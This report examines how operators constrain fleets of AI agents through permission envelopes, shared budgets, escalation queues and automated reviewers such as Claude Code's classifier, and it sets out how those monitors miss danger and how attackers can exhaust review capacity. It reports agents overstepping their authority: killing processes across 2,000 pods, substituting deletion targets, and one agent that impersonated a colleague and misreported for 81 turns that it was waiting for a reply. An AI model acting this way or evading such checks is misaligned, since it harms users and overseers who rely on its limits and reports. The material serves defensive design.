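With many agents, the timing of the check also matters. If two agents each request $170 for the same order at the same instant, both requests could pass because nothing has been paid yet. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for payments by agents, avoids this by checking and reserving an amount in a single step, so that no other request can be processed in between.

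The retailer still has to choose whether to total refunds by order or by customer. If it totals them by order, a customer who complains about five orders can receive $1,000 without anyone reviewing the refunds. Totaling them by customer would catch that, but it would also delay more legitimate refunds to people who shop there often.

### A laboratory's envelope and a template for one

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, November 2026) describes a complete set of limits for an agent in a self-driving laboratory, where software chooses and runs experiments. The agent screened 28 chemical samples. It decided which sample to measure next, sent that sample to an instrument that separates and identifies chemicals, and interpreted the result. Each measurement used one injection into the instrument.

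Before the agent could start, a researcher approved a campaign that fixed the objective, the measuring method, the injection volume, the samples the agent could use and the number of injections. The researcher also had to turn on a separate switch before the agent could act. While the switch was on, the agent didn't need approval for individual injections, but the researcher could turn the switch off at any time.

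The agent couldn't command the instrument directly. Software on the laboratory's server checked each request against the campaign, and a service on the computer attached to the instrument checked it again. An emergency stop blocked new submissions and kept the agent from resuming until a person released the stop. It didn't interrupt an injection already under way. The instrument itself controls each injection, which follows a fixed seven-minute program.

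The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign, and the checks blocked or deferred 12 of them. One was an attempt to inject a sample before the researcher had turned on the switch. Three would have used up budget on samples that were already queued, and three repeated an identical call. The rest involved clashes with another user, a full queue and attempts to create a campaign that already existed. At one point the agent worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher and submitted 13 samples.

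The checks worked in daily use, but mostly against ordinary mix-ups. The campaign did not show whether they would stop an agent that kept trying to get around them. Nobody used the emergency stop during the physical experiment. The checks also control only which requests reach the instrument, so they can't detect whether the chemistry is dangerous.

The human researcher made the only real departure from the approved limits. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change skipped the approval step and went directly into the underlying record. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, so the original limit would have been enough.

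The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini and published in May, offers organisations a template for writing such limits down. It is called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, and it covers one deployment in one workflow, so a company that uses the same agent for refunds and for hiring needs two. Its seven sections cover:

- the agent's identity and scope
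- the users, systems and data it works with
- permitted, conditional and prohibited actions
- the controls that enforce those limits
- the evidence required before release and before any increase in authority
- monitoring, incidents and a log of changes
- approvals and dates for review

The laboratory's campaign approval serves part of the same purpose. It sets the scope, the permitted actions and the amount, and software enforces all of them. The profile also requires every boundary to have a technical enforcement point, and it doesn't allow another AI system to be the only safeguard for a critical boundary. Like Tallam, it prohibits an orchestrator from delegating authority it doesn't have.

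The main difference is that, under the profile, any increase in an agent's authority needs new evidence, a new approval and a log entry. The laboratory had no such process when the researcher wanted ten more injections. The profile also requires the organisation to test its means of pausing and shutting down the agent before the agent goes live, which the laboratory had not done with its emergency stop.

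But the profile is only a document and can't itself block an agent's actions. The World Economic Forum based it on workshops and interviews, and hopes that later versions will be machine-readable so that software can enforce them directly. The laboratory has better evidence that its limits work, though it has less documentation.

### Where envelopes fail

Checking each action separately can miss harm from a combination of actions. In one of Tallam's examples, an agent is allowed to read a confidential quarterly document and to email people outside the company. It could leak the document by reading it and then emailing its contents, without breaking a rule at either step. Tallam proposes letting earlier actions change later permissions, so that once the agent has read the document, it can't send anything outside the company for the rest of the session.

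This is harder in a collective, because one agent can read the document and leave a summary in a shared file, and another that never opened the document can email the summary. To prevent that, the restriction would have to apply to every note and message that carries the information. The World Economic Forum warns that a system made entirely of certified parts can still break policy through the parts' combined behaviour. Reid and colleagues point out that when agents from several companies interact, the interaction can cause failures that no single company's controls can address.

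Listing the necessary tools in advance is also harder for general-purpose work, because an agent that works out its steps as it goes may need ones that nobody anticipated. The laboratory could list them because its agent's only consequential action was injecting a sample. A coding agent's main tool is a command line, which can run almost any program.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, describe the same problem in finance. The payments company Stripe has a platform that connects agents to more than 1,000 skills and tools, and its teams constantly create and change their own agents. The available tools are set separately for each session, so nobody can write a single list for the whole platform. Hsu and colleagues instead propose a ceiling, under which the software would make some kinds of action unavailable to every agent on the platform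 and record the limits that applied in each session. If even one session exceeded the ceiling, that would disprove the company's claim to have one.

A limit high enough for everything Stripe's teams do will be loose for most individual agents, so each agent would still need its own limits. Those limits can also go out of date. Hsu and colleagues note that an agent's risks shift when its model is updated, it gets more tools or its credentials change.

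People also widen limits on purpose, because the limits interrupt them. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written rules to skip some approvals, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% of these rules allow any command and another 43% allow a whole programming language, such as Python. Anthropic considers the second kind practically equivalent to allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

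Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether those percentages refer to all active command-line users or only to those with a rule. About half of active users had more or less removed the limit on commands if the percentages cover everyone, and about a quarter had if they cover only users with a rule. At some point, 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

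Someone who wants an agent to run Python tests has to approve each run or write a rule, and the easiest rule to write allows every Python program, so these users weren't necessarily careless. The researcher in the laboratory also changed a limit in the easiest way available.

One response is to make it harder to broaden an agent's permissions. *AESP* requires a person to authorise any such change, and some also need a biometric check. That would stop an agent from loosening its own limits, but would do less to stop a user from loosening them. Anthropic's Claude Code goes further in the mode where an automated reviewer checks each action, ignoring permission rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary programs. But the rules stay in the user's settings and apply again when the user switches to another mode.

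### Narrow limits and fewer questions

Safin and Balta argue that narrow envelopes can let an agent work more independently, because people have less reason to check an agent that can't do much damage. Their argument counters the usual complaint that narrow envelopes make agents less useful. In the laboratory, one approval covered all 20 injections. If each injection had needed its own approval, someone would have had to be available throughout the eight and a half hours the agent worked alone.

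Safin and Balta describe a similar case in a public-sector organisation, where agents sort incoming documents and email each one to the right department. The agents can read case records, but otherwise they can only sort and send documents. The designers considered having an expert confirm every email but left that step out once the sorting was accurate enough. An expert now sees only the documents that the system sorts with low confidence.

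Neither case includes a comparison of narrow and wide limits on the same work, so the size of the benefit is unknown. In the public-sector case, the check was dropped mainly because accuracy had improved, but also because a person received each email and could notice a mistake. The retailer's refunds, however, go to customers, who may not report being paid too much.

Narrow limits on what an agent can do can leave human reviewers with less to check. If the payment tool can send a refund only to the card that paid for the order, staff who review a $340 refund don't need to check where the money is going, though they still have to decide whether the customer is owed it.

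## How do budgets keep agents to a pace people can handle?

A budget caps what agents may consume or do in a period. It slows a group down only if all the agents share it, because a thousand small separate budgets add up to a large one. The operator also has to budget the reviewers' time. In the example below, an automated reviewer that wrongly flags one harmless action in 200 keeps ten people busy full time.

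### What operators can cap

Each kind of budget misses something. The retailer might set seven of them:

| Budget | Limit at the retailer | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $100,000 of refunds an hour | Harm that costs nothing, such as a false note in a customer's record |
| Model tokens | 200,000 per case | Harm that takes only a few words |
| Actions | 1,200 a minute across all agents | The difference between a $5 refund and a $500 one |
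| Running copies | 1,000 agents | Agents that each work faster |
| Lifespan | 30 minutes per agent | Agents that start a replacement before they expire |
| Irreversible actions | 500 emails to customers an hour | Irreversible actions that nobody thought to list |
| Human attention | 60 held actions an hour | Harm that nothing flags |

Limiting one quantity, such as the number of calls, is an unreliable way to limit another, such as spending. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending from public reports about 21 software projects. The largest reported loss was about $2,150. Khan then tested several ways of enforcing a cap of about half a cent. Limits on the number of calls or rounds did worst, allowing spending of up to 14 times the cap, because some calls cost far more than others. Tools that tracked money did better, but they checked the total after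 each call and so allowed one call too many. Reserving the likely cost before each call, and refusing the call if too little of the budget remained, kept every run within the cap. This works less well for models that reason at length before answering, because their providers charge for hidden reasoning that is hard to estimate in advance.

### A steady rate with room for bursts

The retailer's hourly cap has a weakness. A runaway collective could spend $100,000 in the last few minutes of one hour and another $100,000 at the start of the next. A token bucket prevents this. It works like an account that fills at a steady rate up to a fixed maximum. Every action takes something out, and an action that costs more than the balance has to wait or fail. (These tokens are units of permission, unrelated to the tokens in which developers measure text.)

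Suppose the retailer's bucket holds at most $10,000 and refills at $1,500 a minute. Refunds normally run at about $1,333 a minute, so the bucket stays close to full and can absorb a busy spell. The most that agents can pay out in any t minutes is

maximum spend = 10,000 + 1,500 × t

This allows $100,000 over an hour, as before, but only $25,000 over ten minutes. In the earlier example, a mistaken note tripled refunds to $4,000 a minute, and the hourly cap would have allowed that for 25 minutes. At that pace, the bucket loses $2,500 a minute and is empty after four minutes. From then on, refunds can't exceed $1,500 a minute, which limits the damage while staff try to stop the agents. But an empty bucket also blocks valid refunds, so some customers would have to wait.

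*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) applies the same algorithm to permissions. Its bucket holds 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute, and each permission beyond an agent's basic set drains units for as long as the agent holds it. In the paper's illustration, permission to read a project's code uses 1.5 units a minute, and permission to read and write it uses 12. An agent that reads first, asks to write only when it is ready to make the repair, and then gives up both permissions uses 93 units. Holding read and write access for 20 minutes from the start would use 240. The agent can see these rates and could choose the plan that uses fewer units, but nobody has yet tested whether agents would.

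### Why a limit on each agent isn't enough

Suppose the retailer allows each agent 100 actions an hour but doesn't cap the number of agents. An agent that has used up its 100 can start ten sub-agents, which together get another 1,000 actions, and each of those can start ten more. The total number of actions can keep growing even though every agent stays within its limit.

One remedy is to make agents fund their helpers from their own allowances. *Concordat* (2026), a software tool for connecting agents, deducts the helper's allowance from that of the agent handing over the work. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could have given a helper minus $50 and gained $50 itself. The next version fixed this.

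Splitting an allowance among sub-agents can leave money stuck with one that doesn't need it. Parkinson and colleagues instead have sub-agents draw on their parent's bucket. Sharing a bucket brings back the timing problem from the $170 refunds, in which agents check at the same instant and all get through. This problem appears in 11 entries of Khan's wider catalogue. When Khan reproduced it, a carelessly written shared counter overspent in all 30 runs, while a counter that only one agent could use at a time never overspent.

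Reid and colleagues recommend platform-wide limits on how many sub-agents run at once, how often they call other software and how much they consume. They also recommend a time limit for each agent, so that a sub-agent still running after its parent has stopped eventually shuts down.

Giving each agent its own limit can fail even when agents can't start other agents. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents at a company willing to risk losing $250,000 in a day. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000. An alert about rising prices made it seem sensible to every agent to buy immediately. No agent broke its own limit, but the company's exposure averaged 2.4 times the amount it was willing to risk and exceeded that amount in all 300 runs.

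The problem grew with the number of agents, because the company's tolerance for loss stayed the same. Separate limits were enough for ten agents, but they allowed an exposure of 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000. When every purchase first had to clear one shared ledger, exposure stayed at about half the tolerance, however many agents there were.

Mohammadi also tried halting all the agents once losses reached the limit. Exposure reached 1.03 times the tolerance when loss information arrived instantly, but 2.2 times when it arrived late. A shared budget therefore has to reserve the money before an agent acts.

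### When similar agents act at once

Mohammadi assumed that the agents would react alike, and Anthropic's August 2026 experiments suggest that agents built on the same model often do. In the job-queue flood described earlier, where the agents had no way to coordinate, the system accepted only about one request in 20,000.

Communication didn't always help. In another experiment, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but everyone loses if they all do it. Although the agents could talk to one another, they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same time. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half chose a ray tracer, which renders images, or a compiler, which translates code.

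Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude. But a single company's agents may be more like those in the experiments. The retailer's 1,000 agents, for example, share the same model, instructions and tools.

An operator who sets a budget from average use will underestimate the peaks. If 1,000 agents each call the payment system once a minute at random moments, it receives about 17 calls a second, but if they all retry the moment it recovers from a fault, it receives 1,000 in one second. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that unrestricted retries add load exactly when capacity has fallen. Random delays spread the retries out.

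Refusing requests may not stop a flood of them, because an agent that loses nothing by asking can ask again. In the design by Parkinson and colleagues, each request, even a refused one, raises the price of the next, and the effect fades with time. They simulated a hijacked agent that asked to read one private code repository after another. Its cost rose from 3.5 units a minute with one repository to 49.3 with eight, and its budget couldn't cover a ninth. The cost rose partly because the agent held access to more repositories and partly because it kept asking.

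Anthropic suggests letting agents agree on rules in a shared forum, but says this depends on their instructions and on how cooperative the model is. Reid and colleagues are more sceptical of voluntary restraint when the agents belong to different organisations, because agents that hold back get less. They want the shared system to enforce quotas.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Reviewers' time is also a shared resource, and a large collective can use it up even when almost everything it does is harmless. Suppose each of the retailer's cases takes ten actions. At six cases an hour, each agent takes 60 actions an hour, and 1,000 agents take 60,000. An automated reviewer checks them all. Six are dangerous, and it flags every one, but it also flags 0.5% of the harmless actions by mistake. If a person needs two minutes for each flagged action, an hour looks like this:

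- False alarms: 60,000 × 0.5% = 300
- Time spent on them: 300 × 2 minutes = 600 minutes, or ten people's full time
- Share of the inbox that matters: 6 / 306, or about 2%

There are about 10,000 harmless actions for every dangerous one, so an automated reviewer that clears 99.5% of the harmless ones still sends about 50 false alarms to the human reviewers' inbox for each real one. People tend to stop reading alerts when so many are false.

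Reducing false alarms would help more than hiring. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the inbox would receive 66 items an hour, enough work for 2.2 people, and 9% of them would matter. But a less sensitive reviewer usually misses more real dangers. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) tested an automated reviewer on 125 actions chosen to include many hard cases. The reviewer caught every dangerous action only when it also flagged nearly all the safe ones.

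### How a backlog grows

The retailer has three people, who can clear 90 items an hour if they never pause. Waits become long well before arrivals reach 90, because requests come in clusters and some take longer than others. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, treats escalation as a queue with several staff and gives a standard formula for the average wait. Little's law, a basic result about queues, then gives the size of the backlog:

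average number waiting = arrivals per hour × average wait in hours

For three people who take two minutes per item on average, the results are:

| Arrivals an hour | Average wait | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 53 seconds | 1 |
| 80 | 5 minutes | 6 |
| 88 | 29 minutes | 42 |

Increasing arrivals by 10%, from 80 to 88 an hour, makes the wait about six times as long. An operator can also use Little's law in reverse to calculate the average wait without timing it. If 42 items are usually waiting and 88 arrive each hour, the average wait must be about 29 minutes.

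When more than 90 items arrive an hour, the backlog grows for as long as the agents keep working. *AI Space Physics* (2026) calculates the new backlog by adding new arrivals to the old backlog and subtracting what people can review. With 306 arrivals and 90 reviews an hour, the retailer's backlog grows by 216 items an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 1,728 items are waiting, and at 90 reviews an hour the newest won't reach a person for more than 19 hours.

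The real figures could be worse. In the queueing model of *Queue & AI* (2026), AI assistance can reduce the average human time per task and still lengthen the average wait. Most outputs take little time to check, but an error that gets past review can come back later as a long repair job that delays everything behind it. Escalations can also become more frequent. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates a team whose agents escalate more often per finished item as unresolved flaws build up in the code.

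### When the queue budget runs out

The queue budget limits how many requests reach people. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a similar cap, such as 100 hours of examiners' time a week, for institutions that review AI output. The cap keeps the workload low enough for reviewers to do their job properly. It doesn't shorten the wait, so the institution must still ration access or accept a growing backlog.

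Suppose the retailer sets its queue budget at 60 items an hour. Its three people would then be busy two-thirds of the time, just under the 70% at which operators' performance fell in the studies cited earlier. With 306 items arriving, 246 don't fit. The retailer has five choices:

- **Slow the agents.** They would have to work at about a fifth of their normal pace, so a ten-minute case would take 51 minutes.
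- **Pause low-priority work.** About 800 agents would have to stop if all of them raise alarms equally often, or fewer if the paused work causes most of the alarms.
- **Add reviewers.** Keeping everyone at or below 70% busy would take 15 people, five times the current staff.
- **Refuse by default.** About 241 harmless actions an hour would fail, along with five dangerous ones, if the 60 that people see are a random selection.
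- **Let actions through.** The same 246 would go ahead, including the five dangerous ones.

*SARC* lists refusal by default as one of its remedies and treats it as the fail-safe option. Refusal works well for an action such as deleting a record, but less well for one that prevents harm, such as cancelling a duplicate payment before it leaves the bank. The retailer could slow or postpone most refunds, since customers can usually wait a few hours for their money.

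An operator can also let actions through without openly deciding to. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* mentions that when staffing is tight, the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust the thresholds at which its customer-service agents escalate. Raising a threshold means people have fewer actions to review, but the actions below it go ahead unchecked.

Reid and colleagues call their version of a queue budget a reviewer-capacity threshold. The operator defines the most work each reviewer can sustain in a period, separately for each level of risk, and tracks six measurements:

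- how long requests have been waiting
- how many approvals each reviewer gives per hour
- how long a reviewer spends on each request
- how often agents escalate
- how often reviewers overrule the agent
- how many deliberately planted errors reviewers catch

If the load exceeds the threshold, Reid and colleagues say the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

The planted errors matter most, because a short queue and a high approval rate could mean either that reviewers are efficient or that they are approving work without reading it. Reid and colleagues suggest comparing what people catch at their normal workload with what they would catch given enough time. An operator could run this test at several workloads and set the threshold below the workload at which the catch rate starts to fall.

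Turan used a simulation to show why the threshold matters. The simulated person reviews the first 25 requests perfectly, then becomes less reliable with each one after that, until they catch only 20% of dangerous actions. When this person was sent every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when they were sent only 64% of actions, even though some dangerous actions then skipped review. This result follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue, so it shows that too much escalation can reduce safety, but not where the limit lies for real people.

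An attacker could exploit the same fatigue by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success when the automated reviewer escalated most routine work. A queue budget protects reviewers from such a flood, but the attacker can then use up the budget. Parkinson and colleagues regard this as a way to block work, not a safety failure. That is right if the system refuses actions once the budget runs out, but if it lets them through, an attacker can use up the budget first and then act without review.

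Using a budget better can make it run out less often. When Parkinson and colleagues' hijacked agent ran short, its owner received one request covering 22 private repositories instead of 22 separate prompts, which made the odd behaviour easier to see. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* puts one central program in charge of all the questions, and the program weighs how much each question would delay the others. An agent can keep looking for the answer while it waits, and it withdraws its question if it finds one. In simulations, this reduced a combined measure of delay, searching and interruptions by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask.

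### Useful work and single disasters

Budgets stop useful work as well as harmful work. Mohammadi's shared ledger let through all routine purchases before the price alert but only 14% of those after it. It also left about half of the company's tolerance unused. As a precaution, it charged each purchase at 52% of its price, although the average loss was 25%. Khan's method had a similar drawback, because its default setting reserved four to six times what calls actually cost.

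A gradual limit is less disruptive than a sudden one. *SPOQ* (2026), a method for coordinating software agents, recommends a warning at 80% of the budget, slower work at 90% and a halt at 100%. Parkinson and colleagues let the owner approve extra credit that the agent can use only for the approved task. With either method, someone still has to find out what is using up the budget before raising the limit. If the retailer recalls a faulty product, for example, thousands of valid refunds will look much like the effect of the mistaken note.

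The more serious objection is that a budget may not stop a single disastrous action. A limit of one deletion an hour would still let an agent delete the whole customer database. In Parkinson and colleagues' simulated attack, the budget let the hijacked agent read eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each, long enough to copy them. The agent couldn't publish the code because a separate rule bars an agent from posting publicly once it has handled both private data and text from strangers. Parkinson and colleagues recommend forbidding actions whose misuse can't be undone, or requiring approval every time.

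Mohammadi proposes deducting from the budget the loss that each action would leave after any attempt at recovery. Deleting the customer database would then exceed the whole budget, so the ledger would block it. This works only if somebody has estimated the loss correctly, and Mohammadi acknowledges that losses can exceed the budget when the estimates are wrong. The retailer has a simpler protection, because its case agents have no tool that deletes anything.

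## When should an agent's action wait for a person?

A budget can't stop a single disastrous action, so some actions have to wait for a decision before they run. Operators usually hold an action for a person if it could do serious, irreversible harm. If they hold every action, a reviewer worn out by harmless requests may approve a dangerous one. Several companies now let an automated reviewer decide most cases. These reviewers rarely interrupt anyone, but they miss some dangerous actions, so operators still need a short list of actions that no model can approve alone.

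### Rules for holding an action

The simplest rule is a fixed checkpoint, which Safin and Balta define as a set step where the work pauses every time, whatever the agent has produced. In a tool they describe for matching applicants with public funding programmes, the applicant always checks the system's summary of their project before the search starts. An auditor can tell from the design alone which steps people checked. But people have to review the routine cases as well as the unusual ones.

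An operator can instead decide which actions to hold by how risky and reversible they are. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has guidance titled *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* that sorts actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically, medium-risk actions run and notify the operator, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. At the retailer, an agent could add a note to a customer's record without notifying anyone. Changing the customer's address would need only a notice, because the change stays pending for a day and staff can cancel it. Deleting the record would wait for approval.

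Anthropic's Claude Code team uses a similar scheme for changes to its own software, about 90% of which Claude writes. The team wants to spend as little human review time as it can without causing more incidents or more changes that it has to undo, according to Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*. A classifier reads each change and assigns a level of risk, which determines how many people must approve it. The Japanese technology site @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術* lists the levels:

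| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, features that only staff can use | None, if the automated checks pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, the automatic updater, the model's standing instructions | One |
| High | The most sensitive code | Two |

A second classifier can request human review even when the risk level doesn't require it. Between June and September 2026, the number of changes the team merged more than doubled, while the share it had to undo fell by more than 40%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026). These results can't be attributed to the risk levels alone, because several automated reviews also check every change. The team also watches for increases in incidents or undone changes. If either increases, it concludes that it has only moved human time from reviewing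 to repairing.

An agent can also stop and ask for help. Safin and Balta recommend this where some cases are much harder than others and nobody can list the hard ones in advance. The agent might stop because its confidence is low or its information is contradictory. The funding tool does this when it can't determine whether an applicant is eligible for a programme, and leaves the judgement to the applicant.

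The weakness is that an agent may not realise anything is wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The paper also describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply.

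All of these runs failed, so they don't show how often agents ask for help in time. The analysis was also done by a language model. Still, an agent that has misunderstood its situation is poorly placed to decide whether it needs help. An automated reviewer avoids this problem by judging each action from outside the agent. Operators often use one alongside the other rules.

Whichever rule an operator uses, the hold must actually stop the action. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action goes ahead, from a gate that controls whether the action runs. At the retailer, the payment tool itself must block each payment until it has an approval.

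### One refund in the escalation inbox

Suppose an agent at the retailer asks at 10:00 to refund $340 for a faulty coffee machine. The amount is above $200, so the payment tool saves the exact amount, card and order, and puts the request in the escalation inbox.

Saving the request matters because the agent's access ends after 30 minutes, possibly before anyone has answered. Without a saved copy, another agent would have to write the request again. Wang and colleagues point out that a model may word a repeated request differently, so software that looks for duplicates may miss it. The customer could then get two refunds.

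The inbox estimates how much is at stake in each request. A simple score is the chance that the action is wrong multiplied by the loss that would remain after any attempt at recovery. If 10% of refunds like this $340 one are wrong and the retailer never gets the money back, the score is $34. A request to delete a customer's record might be wrong 2% of the time, with each mistake costing the company $5,000, for a score of $100.

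Four other $340 refunds for the same coffee machine are waiting. All five depend on whether the machine is faulty, so the inbox shows them as one group. Their combined score is $170.

Reviewers have limited time, so the inbox ranks items by the dollars at stake per minute of review. The group of refunds takes three minutes to review, at $57 a minute, so it goes ahead of the deletion, which takes two minutes at $50 a minute. A single refund would also take two minutes, but at only $17 a minute it would rank below the deletion.

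**Routing.** A wrong decision about the group would cost $1,700 instead of $340, so the inbox sends it to the support manager, who can approve up to $2,000. A staff member with a $500 refund limit shouldn't be able to approve the group just because each refund is under that limit.

**Deadline.** The manager has until 10:30 to respond, but she is in a meeting. AWS recommends sending an unanswered request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default, because otherwise agents can wait indefinitely. At 10:30 the inbox passes the group to her deputy, who has the same authority, and gives him until 11:00.

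**Default.** If the deputy doesn't answer either, the retailer keeps holding the refunds and tells the customers about the delay. Holding or refusing an action isn't always the safer choice, so the operator has to choose a default for each kind of action before anyone misses a deadline.

The agent also needs to distinguish a missed deadline from a refusal. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the automated reviewer in its coding agent Codex, the software reports the two separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. An agent that confused them might tell a customer that the company had rejected her claim when it hadn't yet decided.

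**Recheck.** The deputy approves the refunds at 10:50. By then one of the customers may have written again and received a replacement from another agent. Before paying, the payment tool checks that each order still has no refund or replacement and that the amount and card match what the deputy approved. If anything has changed, the tool returns the refund to the inbox.

The Claude Code team has a similar step. Just before a change joins the main code, software reruns every check on the latest version, because two changes that each passed separately can break something together. Jarmak describes a related check for handovers between agents. Each handover gives the job a new number, and the tool that carries out the action refuses requests with an old number, so the previous agent can't act on the job even if it wasn't notified of the handover. The new agent's requests still have to pass the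 ordinary checks.

A recheck can also catch an agent that changes the target after approval. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* mentions a case that OpenAI documented for its model GPT-5.6 Sol. A user had authorised the agent to delete three named virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The agent couldn't find those names and substituted others. A deletion tool that checked the names against the approval would have refused.

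Finally, the inbox records who decided, when and why, as AWS advises. The retailer can use these records to see which rules need changing. For example, if staff never refuse refunds for a recalled product, the retailer could stop holding those refunds for approval.

### Why holding everything can be less safe

Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer, described in the previous section, also bears on how much to escalate. It calculates the person's reliability as follows:

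reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − capacity))

Load is the number of requests the person has reviewed so far, and capacity is the number they can review before they tire. With a capacity of 25, the 45th request is 20 over capacity, so the person's reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6, and a dangerous action then has a 40% chance of getting through. From the 65th request on, reliability stays at 0.2.

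Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which he had labelled dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. An automated reviewer gave each action a risk score and sent actions that scored above a threshold to the simulated person. Turan then looked for the threshold that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

| Person's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
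|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating fewer actions helps only because the ones the automated reviewer doesn't escalate are mostly harmless, so the person reaches the dangerous ones sooner. If the reviewer chose at random which actions to escalate, the result would be worse than escalating everything. This is because a dangerous action always gets through if the person never sees it, whereas even the most tired simulated person catches one in five.

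Ranking the inbox could therefore help as much as shortening it. By Turan's formula, a person with a capacity of 25 who reviewed all 125 actions, but saw the 83 dangerous ones first, would let through only 37% of those 83. No operator can rank actions that well, and only actions waiting at the same time can be ranked against each other. But an operator who can't safely send fewer actions for review may still be able to improve their order.

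Operators can't use the simulation to decide what share of actions to escalate, because its fatigue curve is assumed and many of its 125 actions are hard cases. Its reviewers also start out perfect, whereas the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

People may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan had a language model play three kinds of reviewer and label the 125 actions. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. A reasonable person might therefore have approved some of the "dangerous" actions that got through in the simulation.

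### How Claude Code's automated reviewer works

During a long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs programs. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode, the automated reviewer in Claude Code, flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic reports this as one of three incidents that the reviewer prevented. A fixed checkpoint might well have missed the commands, because operators can place checkpoints only at steps that someone expects.

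Claude Code sends only some actions to this reviewer. Anthropic's engineers exempted actions that only read or search, and edits to files in the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse later. Shell commands, web requests and the launch of sub-agents generally go to the reviewer, a Claude model acting as a classifier. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it would block the action, it reviews the same information again and reasons through the decision.

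The second look reduces false alarms. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, while the two together blocked 0.4%. But the second look also lets through some dangerous actions that the quick check had caught. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so they can't lead the classifier to approve a dangerous action. It also removes tool results, because a web page or file might contain hostile instructions. In Anthropic's tests, a version that included both was worse at catching actions that went too far. The drawback is that the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned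 that name, the agent may have looked it up or made it up.

Under the classifier's rules, anything the user hasn't asked for is unauthorised. A request to "clean up my branches", for example, doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them. By that standard, a general request to tidy up a cluster wouldn't have authorised killing processes on 2,000 pods.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier that reviews the agent's actions recognised the danger but accepted a loosely related request as permission. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

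Permission is harder to judge when one agent delegates to another. A sub-agent gets its instructions from the orchestrator instead of the user, so anything the orchestrator asks for looks authorised. Claude Code therefore checks the task at the handover, when it can still compare the task with the user's request. After the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews all its actions in case something the sub-agent read misled it. If the classifier finds a problem, the orchestrator gets the results with a warning.

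When Claude Code blocks an action, it tells the agent why and instructs it to find a safer way to continue, so most false alarms never reach a person. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, it goes back to asking the user to approve actions. If the agent is running unattended, Claude Code ends the run instead.

Those limits apply to each session, so a thousand agents with two blocks each would reach 2,000 blocks without alerting anyone. An operator also needs a count across all the agents, since a sudden rise could mean that they are all making the same mistake.

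Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even with the user's permission. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A company can add its own rules of this kind.

Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test the reviewer by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more context, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved version caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

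Neither the 7% nor the 17% measures how often the reviewer misses danger in ordinary use. Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses, and Anthropic tested an earlier version of the reviewer on only 52 real cases.

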